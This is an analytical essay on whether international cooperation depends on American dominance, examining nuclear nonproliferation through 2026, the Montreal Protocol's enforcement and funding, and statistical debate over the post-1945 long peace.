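The withdrawals of the 1970s were choices that a later president could reverse. In *The End of Inhibition?*, Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is now losing its force for reasons no single president can reverse. They think the policy rested on material power, agreement between the two American parties, and legitimacy in the eyes of other governments, and that all three are eroding.

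By one common index of the resources needed for conventional war, the American share of world power fell from 15% in 1989 to 13% in 2016, while China's rose from 11% to 23%. The American share was consistently above 20% in the 1960s, when the United States was pressing West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions. The index probably overstates China's power because it counts population and steel production, but the American share of world output also fell, from 20% in 1990 to 16% in 2021. The American decline in civilian nuclear exports is steeper. The United States supplied only 4 of the 33 foreign-built reactors begun since 2000, while China and Russia supplied 19.

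A country that sells few reactors has little power to attach conditions to the sale. In 2014 the United States wanted Vietnam to forgo uranium enrichment in return for nuclear cooperation, but Japan and Russia were both willing to sell reactors on easier terms, and the United States had to settle for a non-binding statement of intent. It has since tried to regain some of its position as a supplier. Park Ji-won (2026), in *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*, quotes an American official who put recent investment in enrichment at about $3 billion and called South Korean companies "almost mandatory" partners in American nuclear expansion. The American industry therefore depends partly on a country whose nuclear ambitions the United States once stopped.

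Loss of agreement within the United States makes its promises and threats less believable. The Senate approved a missile treaty with Moscow with 93 votes in 1992, but New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, got only 71 in 2010. The United States signed a nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018 after a change of president. 72% of Iranians surveyed afterwards agreed that the experience showed concessions were not worthwhile. On legitimacy, Anderson and colleagues point to record low opinions of the United States abroad in 2020 and to non-nuclear states that increasingly see Washington as an obstacle to disarmament.

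Anderson and colleagues' argument applies better to adversaries than to allies. Iran could sell oil to China when the United States imposed sanctions, so China's rise directly reduced the penalty Iran faced. South Korea and Japan cannot turn to China for protection, because China and North Korea are much of what they fear. Washington therefore still has a lot of leverage over them, though it may have to offer more in return. In April 2023 it promised South Korea closer consultation on nuclear matters and more visits by American forces, and Seoul reaffirmed that it would not build a bomb. Anderson and colleagues deny that a wave of new nuclear states is imminent, because American policy is only one of many influences on these decisions.

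### Allies in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has given allies new reasons to doubt American protection. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and Regional Nuclear Capabilities* (2026) notes that the 2026 National Defense Strategy does not explicitly mention extended deterrence. Under the strategy, allies are to "take primary responsibility" for their own defence, with more limited American support. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 8/27/26* (2026), Trump announced in August that he would scale back major exercises with South Korea, citing his relationship with the North Korean leader.

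The United States still keeps nuclear weapons in Europe, and the head of US Strategic Command told Congress in 2026 that the country wanted to speed up the deployment of additional regional nuclear forces. *US unlikely to send tactical nuclear weapons back to Korean Peninsula* (Bahk, 2026) describes a Pentagon effort to give such weapons a larger role in defending allies against China or Russia. The troops and weapons matter less if allies doubt that a president would use them. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (2026), James Acton and Ankit Panda expect American commitments to become less credible whichever nuclear strategy Washington chooses.

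These doubts have revived the idea of "friendly proliferation", in which Washington would allow or even help some allies to acquire nuclear weapons. *"Friendly" Nuclear Proliferation and its Discontents* (Dalton, 2026) lists Germany, Japan, Poland, South Korea, Sweden and Ukraine as friendly states with at least some public debate about acquiring nuclear weapons. All but Ukraine are formal American allies. CSIS interviewed 42 American experts, 21 of whom opposed the idea. Nineteen, describing the mood among experts rather than their own views, said that opinion was more favourable than five or ten years ago, or moving that way. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, had been open to the idea before he took office, but has since said that Washington would "strenuously oppose" proliferation.

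What these states have done so far falls well short of a weapons programme:

| Country | Recent conduct | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, Sweden, Ukraine | Public debate about nuclear weapons | Talk |
| Poland | The president wants work on nuclear defences to begin; a deputy defence minister rejects having warheads on Polish soil | Talk |
| Japan | Officials discuss the issue; the government says it does not want a bomb | Talk, alongside long-standing civilian plants that could make bomb material |
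| South Korea | Public support for a bomb; requests for more freedom to make nuclear fuel | Talk and some hedging |

South Korea has gone furthest. The Diplomat's *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) cites a survey in which nearly 77% of South Koreans thought the country needed its own nuclear weapons programme. The government is negotiating with the United States over nuclear-powered submarines. In *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official* (2026), Lee reports that Eliot Kang, a former senior American official, warned that talk of nuclear weapons could complicate those negotiations. So South Korea still wants things that the United States can refuse. It also has a commercial reason to be interested in enrichment, since it relies heavily on nuclear power and exports reactors.

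As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any American ally has started a nuclear weapons programme, and none has left the NPT. Japan and South Korea still say they do not want nuclear weapons. In late November, Inter Press Service's *In Seoul, a Search for Security Beyond Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) described lawmakers from both countries discussing how to reduce nuclear dangers while depending on American protection.

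This is some evidence that restraint does not need a reliable protector, but it is too early to give it much weight. South Korea authorized a programme in late 1974, more than four years after the American notice of July 1970. At that pace, an ally that began to lose faith in 2025 would decide in 2029. Dalton thinks allies may wait for the 2028 presidential election before choosing. A programme might also have already started in secret, since Washington did not learn of Park's plans until more than two years after his first order.

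A rough calculation shows how long the test might take. Suppose that while American protection is in doubt, each of Dalton's six countries has a 10% chance of starting a programme in any year if the protection account is right, and a 1% chance if the free-cooperation account is right. The probability that nobody starts one in two such years is 0.9¹², or 28%, on the first account and 0.99¹², or 89%, on the second, which favours free cooperation by about three to one. Over ten such years, the probabilities are about 0.2% and 55%, which would favour it by about 300 to one. The percentages are invented, and the six decisions are not independent, because one ally's programme would encourage others. Still, two years without a new programme should change anyone's mind only a little.

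The enforcement account allows an even longer delay, because American sanctions laws are still in force and a government that wanted a bomb would still have to expect penalties. On that account, the delay is measured from when Washington shows that it will excuse an ally. Dalton argues that threats to withdraw protection have already lost much of their effect, because allies probably take the risk of American abandonment into account whatever they do.

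Allies also face deterrents that do not come from Washington. A nuclear arsenal takes several years to build, and during that time an ally would be exposed to sabotage or attack by its enemies and to economic punishment by China, which has used trade measures against South Korea and Japan. A democratic government would probably also have to win an election while the programme was under way. If allies continue to abstain, enforcement by America's rivals may therefore be part of the reason. In Europe, another protector may partly replace the United States. In March 2026 President Macron announced a strategy of "forward deterrence" that includes cooperation with France's neighbours. If that keeps Germany or Poland from wanting a bomb, it will show that protection matters even when it does not come from the United States.

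### Weaker rules for a friend, war with an enemy

Washington has meanwhile relaxed one of its own rules. In July 2026 it signed a civilian nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could lead to uranium enrichment there. Enrichment would depend on a two-year joint study of whether it made commercial sense, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). In most agreements of this kind, Washington expects the partner to adopt the Additional Protocol, but the Saudi agreement relies on separate safeguards that cover only facilities built under the deal. AGSI expected the agreement to come into force in December, although the White House insists that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia establishes relations with Israel.

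The agreement helps Saudi Arabia to hedge, but is not evidence of a weapons programme. It may preserve some American influence, because Saudi Arabia could otherwise buy reactors from Russia or China with fewer conditions. But it also makes it harder for Washington to refuse similar terms to other countries. Within days, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the agreement to demand the same freedom for South Korea. American pressure on other countries to forgo enrichment worked partly because Washington applied it to most of its partners, and each exception gives other governments a reason to ask for one.

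American enforcement against Iran has become much more violent. The United States bombed Iran's underground nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second American-Israeli war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. Iran's case tests how much enforcement by force can achieve, but not what happens when a protector leaves, because its present government never had American protection. Dalton judges that the 2025 bombing did a lot of damage but left Iran with the option of building a bomb.

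In October Inkstick's *Will Iran Ditch the Non-Proliferation Treaty?* (2026) described Iran as undecided about staying in the treaty. In November members of its parliament were debating withdrawal and a change of nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). On 23 November Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026), the Russian parliament's newspaper, reported that an Iranian committee chairman had said Iran's parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law once the country's leaders decided on one. Iran had not left by then, but its hesitation is hardly free cooperation, since leaving would invite another attack.

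Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. One is that a hostile state can suffer terrible damage for coming close to a bomb. The other is that a state without a bomb can be attacked while still in the treaty, whereas North Korea left the treaty, built a bomb and has not been attacked. The second lesson may matter more to American allies, because they have little reason to expect an American attack but some reason to fear a nuclear-armed neighbour.

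### A treaty without an agreed text

The war also dominated the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document, which Viet called "disastrous for this regime".

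The review conference's failure to reach consensus matters less than it sounds. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as stressing that the treaty's legal obligations remain. Members expressed general support for the treaty throughout. Earlier conferences also failed, including the one in 2005, when American power was near its height, and the one in 2015, when the United States itself blocked agreement. An agreed text is therefore a poor measure of American influence or nuclear restraint. The treaty has so far lasted much as Keohane would expect, but the United States has not left it, so its survival doesn't show that it could last without American support.

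But Washington seems less committed to the process than it was in 1995. In 2026 the American representative said the review conference might have lost its relevance. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, proposes that China, France and Britain lead nuclear diplomacy while Washington and Moscow are unwilling to. She makes the proposal in *Nuclear Deterrence Is Changing—So Must Diplomacy*, which the Hoover Institution published in September 2026.

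New START expired in February 2026, but neither the United States nor Russia is rushing to exceed its limit of 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. She suggests that China, France and Britain jointly promise not to undermine that limit. She also suggests that they promote a ban on nuclear warheads for short- and intermediate-range missiles and drones, with exceptions for states that insist on them, so that the rapid spread of these weapons does not create a new nuclear danger.

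These three states could form the kind of small group that Snidal thought could replace a hegemon. The first promise would require almost nothing of Britain and France, since each deploys fewer than 300 warheads. It would require more of China, which has about 620 and is building quickly. The ban would require more of every state that already has missiles that can carry either kind of warhead, including China. At the review conference, China's delegate said his country had no interest in the multilateral arms talks that Washington had proposed, though he objected mainly to what he saw as an American attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament. Neither suggestion would give South Korea or Poland a new protector, or punish a state that built a bomb.

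## Ozone protection

Of the three cases, ozone protection looks most like free cooperation. Every country had ratified the Montreal Protocol by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*, whereas the NPT still has holdouts. The protocol's main penalty is a ban on trading the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) points out that the members have never had to impose the ban.

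But American officials proposed that penalty and most of the cuts, and they pressed reluctant European governments to accept both. On balance, the evidence suggests that the treaty began largely as an American project and that members came to comply with it for their own reasons.

### The ban Americans placed on themselves

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and break apart, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet observed any damage. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, much of it in spray cans. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosols by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from all but essential sprays, and American production of sprays containing CFCs fell by nearly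 95%.

The United States adopted the ban out of self-interest. No treaty required it, and it cost Americans little because other propellants were available. But it gave Washington a reason to care about other countries' rules, because European producers overtook American ones and a tonne of CFCs released in Europe harms Americans as much as a tonne released at home. *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019) describes the later treaty as a tool for imposing on the world a level of protection that American law already required.

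That description fits the early talks well. In 1983 Washington asked other countries to ban CFC aerosols, which would have cost American companies almost nothing. The European Community answered with a cap on production capacity, which its own producers could have met without cutting anything. The description fits the final negotiations less well, because by 1986 Washington was proposing deep cuts in all the main uses of CFCs, including the refrigerators and air conditioners that the 1978 ban had not touched. But State Department officials argued that the EPA would have to regulate those uses even if the treaty failed. American companies could therefore expect stricter rules at home, and they wanted their competitors to face the same ones.

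The United States was also slow to take the lead. In 1982, under President Reagan, American delegates said that with hindsight they would not have regulated aerosols. The United Nations Environment Programme had been organizing talks since 1977, and in 1983 Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group to push for international cuts. The United States joined the group only late that year. Neither effort needed American pressure, but they had produced no binding cuts by the time the United States joined.

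### What acting alone was worth

In the late 1980s the EPA estimated what controls on CFCs would be worth to the United States. Sunstein reproduces its figures, which are in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone lost by 2050 | Ozone lost by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US makes the treaty's cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
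| All members make the cuts | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures, acting alone would have returned about 65 dollars for every dollar spent, so the United States had reason to act even without partners. It was like Olson's large state, which gains enough from a public good to pay for it alone. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it had no reason to cheat even if everyone else did.

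But the United States could not have solved the problem alone, even if it wanted to act alone. American cuts would have saved only one percentage point of ozone by 2100, because other countries' growing emissions would have destroyed nearly all the ozone the cuts had protected. Most of the $1.4 trillion benefit of acting alone came from delaying the damage. Other countries' participation was worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States ($3,575 billion minus $1,373 billion), which gave it a very strong reason to threaten, pay or persuade them.

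The amounts are too uncertain to take literally. The EPA counted skin cancers out to 2165, and its estimate of the benefits for the United States alone is about three times the roughly $1.1 trillion that a later Canadian study found for the whole world up to 2060. The Canadian study put the world's costs at $235 billion. Still, the conclusion holds unless the EPA overstated the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65.

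A similar calculation influenced American policy. In 1987 the Interior Department, the Commerce Department and some White House staff attacked the proposed treaty. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel wanted to wait for a scientific consensus and objected that many countries might not join. The President's Council of Economic Advisers then found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than the controls would cost, and Reagan sided with the negotiators. If he had sided with Hodel, the United States might have obstructed the treaty instead of being its most powerful supporter.

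### Pressure on Europe

Richard Benedick, a State Department official, was the chief American negotiator from 1985. In his later testimony to the Senate, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick 2005), he named the twelve-member European Community as the main opponent. Company executives often sat on its delegations, and his team once came across an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

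Some of the argument was about markets. Washington and its partners wanted to limit each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. According to an account published by ADST, an archive of American diplomatic history, Europe exported about 40% of its output, so under a production limit it could have supplied its own users by exporting less. Importing countries would have borne the shortage. The final treaty limited both production and consumption.

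The American campaign relied mostly on persuasion. Embassies explained the science to foreign governments, and the State Department encouraged American environmental groups to get their European and Japanese counterparts to lobby at home. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. Members of Congress also threatened countries that refused to share the burden by drafting trade restrictions against them. Militello mentions these bills as one form of pressure among many. It is hard to tell how much they contributed, because a European government that feared losing American customers would have had little reason to say so.

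The treaty that governments signed in September 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. This was a compromise between the American proposal of a 95% cut and the European offer of a freeze. Sunstein cites the historian Edward Parson's judgment that the most important cause was the extreme position American officials held for months against opposition at home and abroad. So American pressure probably explains why the cuts were so large so early.

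It explains much less of what came next. In March 1988 an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer had thinned over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were to blame for the Antarctic hole British scientists had discovered three years earlier. A year later European ministers agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush endorsed the same goal the next day. In 1990 the members wrote a complete phase-out into the treaty, and in 1992 they moved the date for rich countries forward to 1996. By then, Falkner writes in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, the two sides had nearly swapped roles. Most European governments wanted an early end to some of the chemicals that had replaced CFCs, while the United States was more cautious.

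If the evidence of 1988 would have changed European minds anyway, a treaty without American pressure might have come two or three years later than it did. That delay would have mattered, because some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for a century, but it would have been very different from having no treaty. The counterargument is that American government scientists led much of the research, and that without the 1987 treaty there would have been nothing to tighten. This is a good argument that American wealth and diplomacy were important, but it has little to do with American threats.

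### Why the chemical companies changed sides

The American company DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, endorsed international limits in 1986. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, rejects the European suspicion that American producers had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty that would force everyone to buy them. DuPont had stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. The substitutes it eventually sold cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so they would have been worth developing only if the law forced customers to switch.

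The companies therefore wanted a treaty partly because they expected one. Once DuPont believed that regulation was coming, it had reason to prefer rules that covered its foreign competitors and gave it a world market for substitutes. According to Falkner, it spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. The British producer ICI had helped turn its government against strict controls, but by 1990 it too saw a chance to profit from substitutes, and Britain's position changed as well.

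Falkner argues that companies and the treaty shaped each other equally, because governments relied on companies to find out which cuts were feasible. For example, when Europe later pushed against some replacement chemicals, its governments favoured the stricter rule that suited ICI. ICI had committed to a newer group of substitutes that contained no chlorine, while DuPont was also expanding production of an older group that still did some damage to ozone. Self-interest mostly drove this cooperation, and by then the interests were no longer mainly American.

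James Murdoch and Todd Sandler go further in *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997). They studied CFC emissions in 61 countries in the late 1980s and found that the reductions fitted a model in which each country decides for itself how much to cut emissions. Many countries made earlier and deeper cuts than the Montreal Protocol required. Murdoch and Sandler suspected that the protocol was more a symbol of what governments already meant to do than a real bargain among them.

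If Murdoch and Sandler are right, neither American pressure nor the treaty deserves much credit for the first cuts. But the countries they studied made many of those cuts while governments were negotiating the treaty or waiting for it to take effect. A company that expected a 50% limit had reason to start early, and its early cuts would look voluntary in the data. DeSombre thinks such a deep change in industry would have been inconceivable without international rules. Sunstein, who accepts much of Murdoch and Sandler's account, also doubts that all the cuts would have happened without the prospect of a treaty.

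Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would also expect countries to exceed the required cuts under a shallow agreement. "Shallow" fairly describes the 1987 text for countries that had already given up CFC aerosols, but not the complete phase-out that followed, which forced whole industries to change their equipment.

### A penalty that nobody had to use

The treaty bans members from trading the controlled chemicals, and products that contain them, with countries outside it. Barrett regards this ban as the main reason countries joined and complied. To illustrate his argument with invented numbers, suppose that joining costs a country 2 because it has to replace its CFCs, and that staying out costs it 0.5 in lost trade for every country that has joined. If four others are members, both options cost 2 and the country is indifferent. If five are, staying out costs 2.5, so it joins.

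A country that makes its own CFCs has much less to lose. In this example the trade ban costs it only 0.1 per member:

| Other countries in the treaty | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out, for an importer | Cost of staying out, for a producer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 2 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

If all the countries are importers, there are two stable outcomes: either no country joins or all do. No country wants to join first, because a single member would pay 2 without avoiding any loss of trade. Once all have joined, none wants to leave. There is a tipping point between these outcomes. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives a similar account of the real ozone treaty, in which the market open to outsiders shrank as members joined, until countries had little choice but to join.

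A large country makes the tipping point easier to reach. Suppose joining costs an importer 2, while staying out costs it 1.5 in lost trade with the United States and 0.5 for each ordinary member. Joining is then worthwhile once the United States and two ordinary members are in, whereas without the United States it would take five ordinary members. But the American contribution matters less as the membership grows. With the United States and 19 ordinary members in the treaty, staying out costs 11. If the United States leaves, staying out still costs 9.5, well above the cost of joining. So a treaty of this kind could need a dominant state to get started and then survive without one.

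This argument assumes that the members would carry out their threat to ban trade. A trade ban usually hurts the countries that impose it, which gives them a reason to back down. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because of leakage. If members closed their CFC factories but kept trading freely with outsiders, production would move to the outsiders, and the members would lose the business without saving the ozone layer. They therefore had their own reasons to keep those goods out and did not need the United States to force them to.

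The treaty's trade ban was certainly enforcement, since to an importing country in 1989 a ban by several dozen governments was at least as coercive as a ban by one. It is less clear whether the ban counts as hegemony, though the American role in it was large. Washington put trade measures into its draft of the treaty, partly to protect American companies, and bills in Congress suggested that the United States might impose its own measures if the treaty had none.

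The ban differs from American sanctions on a would-be nuclear state in two ways. It would apply to the United States if the United States left, so it restrains even the strongest member, and no single government decides when to use it. Barrett argues in Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009) that the penalty was legitimate because every party had a voice in the process that produced it. More than half of the sixty or so countries at the Montreal meeting were developing ones. They surely had less influence on the text than Washington did, but they could stay out of the treaty, and for a while most of the important ones did.

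The treaty's later rules reduced American control further. Members can bring forward the phase-out date for a chemical by a two-thirds majority, which since 1990 has had to include a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, so on paper the United States can lose a vote and have to comply. The ban is therefore better described as collective enforcement that an American proposal helped to create. This matters for the argument about a guardian because it shows that a penalty can work without a single authority behind it.

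### Paying the countries that stayed out

The trade ban did not bring in China or India, which could make their own CFCs. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick that ozone was a "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." DeSombre notes that Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users among developing countries that joined before the members agreed to pay. Forecasters thought India and China alone might account for a third of world consumption by 2008. If both had stayed out, they could also have supplied other outsiders with CFCs, which would have weakened the ban's effect on all of them.

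The solution was the Multilateral Fund, which the members agreed on in London in 1990. Rich countries pay into it on a scale based on their United Nations dues, and it covers the extra costs of giving up the chemicals for poorer members. In the example, a producer would join without help only if more than 20 others were members. If the fund pays 1.6 of its joining cost of 2, the producer joins once more than four others are in. Barrett stresses that the two instruments work together, because the payments ensure that a poor country loses nothing by joining while the trade ban makes it lose something by staying out. China joined soon after the London agreement, and India followed in 1992.

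Payments are inducements, so this part of the record shows neither enforcement nor unaided cooperation. The fund was not an American initiative, and Washington opposed it at first because it feared that developing countries would demand the same for every other environmental problem. They did make such demands, and DeSombre finds similar promises in all the major global environmental treaties of the following decade. Washington's reluctance is odd in light of the EPA's figures. All donors together had paid in about $2.5 billion by 2009, roughly a thousandth of the $2.2 trillion that other countries' participation was supposedly worth to the United States alone.

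Paying countries to stop also gave some of them a reason to produce more first. In 1996 China asked for money to convert one factory making halons, fire-fighting chemicals that destroy ozone, while it was building others. The fund's executive committee, which has equal numbers of rich and poor members, ended such payments and refused to pay for closing any factory built after August 1995. A committee in which the United States could not outvote the developing countries therefore imposed conditions on a large state.

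### Cheating in eastern China

Members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a chemical once common in insulating foam, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), an American government agency, reported in *Nature* that the amount in the atmosphere was falling much more slowly than expected. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012, although nobody had reported any new production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

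The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group based in London, then contacted Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them said they used CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global rise to eastern China, mainly to Shandong and Hebei provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories, shut down illegal production and prosecuted some of those involved. Two further studies in *Nature* in 2021 found that emissions from eastern China had returned to about their earlier level by 2019.

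No public evidence suggests that an American threat made China act. The treaty's members asked China for explanations at their meetings but did not use their power under the treaty to suspend its trading rights. China may have acted to protect its reputation or its standing with the fund, which had paid it to close its CFC factories. The breach fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation fairly well, since it seems to have come from businesses that the government had failed to control. A similar problem arose in the 1990s, when smugglers brought CFCs into the United States and Western Europe, probably in large part from Russia. Russia's economy was collapsing, and the members gave it extra time to comply.

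The case is less reassuring about detection, because about five years passed between the start of the increase and the first public report. With the payoffs used earlier for Axelrod's game, retaliation after a five-year delay deters cheating only if governments give next year at least about 0.87 times the weight they give this year. A government considering deliberate cheating might have thought it worthwhile. American scientists noticed the problem first, so the United States also mattered in a way unrelated to threats.

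### When the United States wanted an exception

American restraint was weaker over methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to kill soil pests. Rich members were supposed to give it up by 2005, except for critical uses that the other members approved. The United States asked to keep using 39% of what it had used in 1991, mainly for crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. Other governments objected, and a meeting in Nairobi in 2003 ended without agreement. The members had to hold a special meeting in Montreal the following March, where they allowed the United States about 35%. This was around two-thirds of all the exemptions they granted for 2005.

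Washington kept applying to the other countries for exemptions, although none of them could have forced American farmers to stop using the chemical. Some members of Congress wanted to grant the exemptions without the other countries' consent, and in 2006 an American appeals court ruled that decisions by the treaty's parties were not binding law in the United States. Washington still accepted less than it had asked for, and it asked for less as alternatives improved. Its last exemption, for 2016, was for about 235 tonnes, less than 1% of the 1991 amount. The phase-out was delayed to suit the treaty's most powerful member, but the treaty did not collapse, and other countries did not use the American exemptions as an excuse to abandon their own phase-outs.

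American support has since become less certain. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organizations and agreements, including the main United Nations climate treaty. The Montreal Protocol was not on the list. Staying in is easy to explain without any concern for the ozone layer, because the trade ban would otherwise apply to American chemical companies. But the administration's budget request for 2026 included nothing for the account that normally pays the American contribution to the Multilateral Fund. It also proposed to eliminate NOAA's research arm, which includes the laboratory that detected the CFC-11 emissions. (Congress sets the actual spending, so these were only proposals.)

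American money would be easier to replace than American monitoring. The United States provides at most 22% of the fund's contributions, so the other donors could cover its share by paying about 28% more. They might hesitate, and poorer members have used shortfalls as a reason to delay before. In 1999 Malaysia said it would postpone its phase-out of CFCs until more funding arrived. Other countries also have monitoring stations, and those in South Korea and Japan did much to locate the Chinese emissions. But NOAA has been measuring CFC-11 around the world since the 1970s, and if it stopped, the next illegal factory would probably take longer to find.

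## Peace among the great powers since 1945

We have no draft text or voting record showing how hard Washington pushed for peace among the great powers, because that peace did not come out of a negotiation like the one in Montreal. The peace may not even need explaining, since wars between great powers are rare and a long gap between them can be luck.

### What there is to explain

The "long peace" usually means that no two great powers have fought a direct war since 1945. The Korean War is an exception if China counted as a great power at the time, because Chinese troops entered the war in October 1950 and fought American troops until the armistice of July 1953. Soviet pilots also fought American pilots over Korea, in aircraft with Chinese or North Korean markings. Neither the Soviet nor the American government admitted this publicly, because doing so would have created pressure to escalate.

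The phrase often covers two other changes. Conquerors have kept little of the land they seized after 1945, and for several decades states went to war with each other less often. The three changes may have different causes. Nuclear weapons may explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war, but cannot explain why most African states have left their colonial borders alone.

### Whether the peace could be chance

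Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested whether the years after the Second World War differ from those before. He used a standard data set, the Correlates of War, which lists 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He called a war large if it was in the top quarter by battle deaths, which meant at least 26,625. Up to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003 there were five, or one every 12.8 years.

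Clauset then generated artificial histories. He kept the real starting dates but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, so no period was inherently more peaceful than another. About 62% of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and as free of large wars as 1940–2003. A few wars are far larger than the rest, so long runs of smaller ones are normal. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last about 100 years beyond 2003 before it stood out clearly from chance. Having no large wars at all would shorten that time by only a few decades.

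Clauset claims to have ruled out only a dramatic change, and he grants that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test. He also suggests that Europe may have become more peaceful while wars grew more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would leave the world total about the same.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion from the same data set in *Only the Dead* (2019). According to the Mershon Center, a research centre at Ohio State University, he found that any apparent decline in the deadliness of war was within the normal range of variation. But the rate at which states start conflicts did change. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his estimate that, apart from the world wars, this rate quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War and then fell by more than half. On that measure, the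 peace began around 1990 rather than 1945. *Trends in International Warfare*, a summary from his research group, adds that the prevailing international order strongly influences how often conflicts begin. This finding is compatible with a hegemon having an effect.

Other statisticians think the data show a change. Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel (2020) found a stronger case for a real decline when they divided battle deaths by world population and compared the periods before and after 1950 instead of 1945. Clauset objects that world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline, even if states fight just as they did before. His measure seems better for studying how states behave, although deaths relative to population are better for estimating a person's risk of dying in a war. Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Nygård (2020) modelled wars of every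 size instead of concentrating on the largest, and found that battle deaths most likely shifted downwards around 1950.

All these tests cover wars between any states, and the absence of great-power war is a narrower claim. Between 1816 and 1945 great powers fought each other in seven major wars: the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 over Italy and Germany, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. At that rate the 81 years since 1945 should have brought about 4.4 more, and chance would produce none only about 1% of the time. But there were about six great powers before 1945 and fewer afterwards. Six powers make 15 pairs that could fight, while two make only one. If the risk is proportional to the number of pairs, the answer depends on who counts as a great power:

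| Great powers after 1945 | Pairs | Wars expected | Wars fought | Chance of so few |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain, France (1946–2026) | 10 | 2.9 | 1 (Korea) | 21% |
| United States and Soviet Union only (1946–1989) | 1 | 0.16 | 0 | 85% |

The calculation is crude because a war between two powers often draws in others. But on either list the peace is not improbable enough to rule out luck, and part of it may be due to there being fewer great powers.

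The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026) recorded eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its records begin in 1946. It counts a conflict once it has killed 25 people in a year. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, lists fighting between India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Thailand and Cambodia, along with several clashes involving Israel, Iran, Yemen and the United States.

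Most of these conflicts were brief and killed far fewer than 1,000 people. Russia's war on Ukraine killed at least 94,700 in 2025 alone, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war. It was the first war between states to pass that threshold since the end of his data. Adding it gives six large wars in the 86 years from 1940 to 2025, or one every 14 years, slightly less often than the post-war average he reported. The war does not show that the long peace was an illusion, at least by this measure.

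### How a dominant power could prevent war

If the pattern is real, American power is one possible cause. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the world after the Soviet collapse would be peaceful because it had only one great power. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead, but now no other state could hope to win such a contest against the United States, so none had reason to start one. Lesser powers also had less reason to compete with each other, because the side the United States backed would almost certainly win. Wohlforth thought the main danger was that the United States would disengage.

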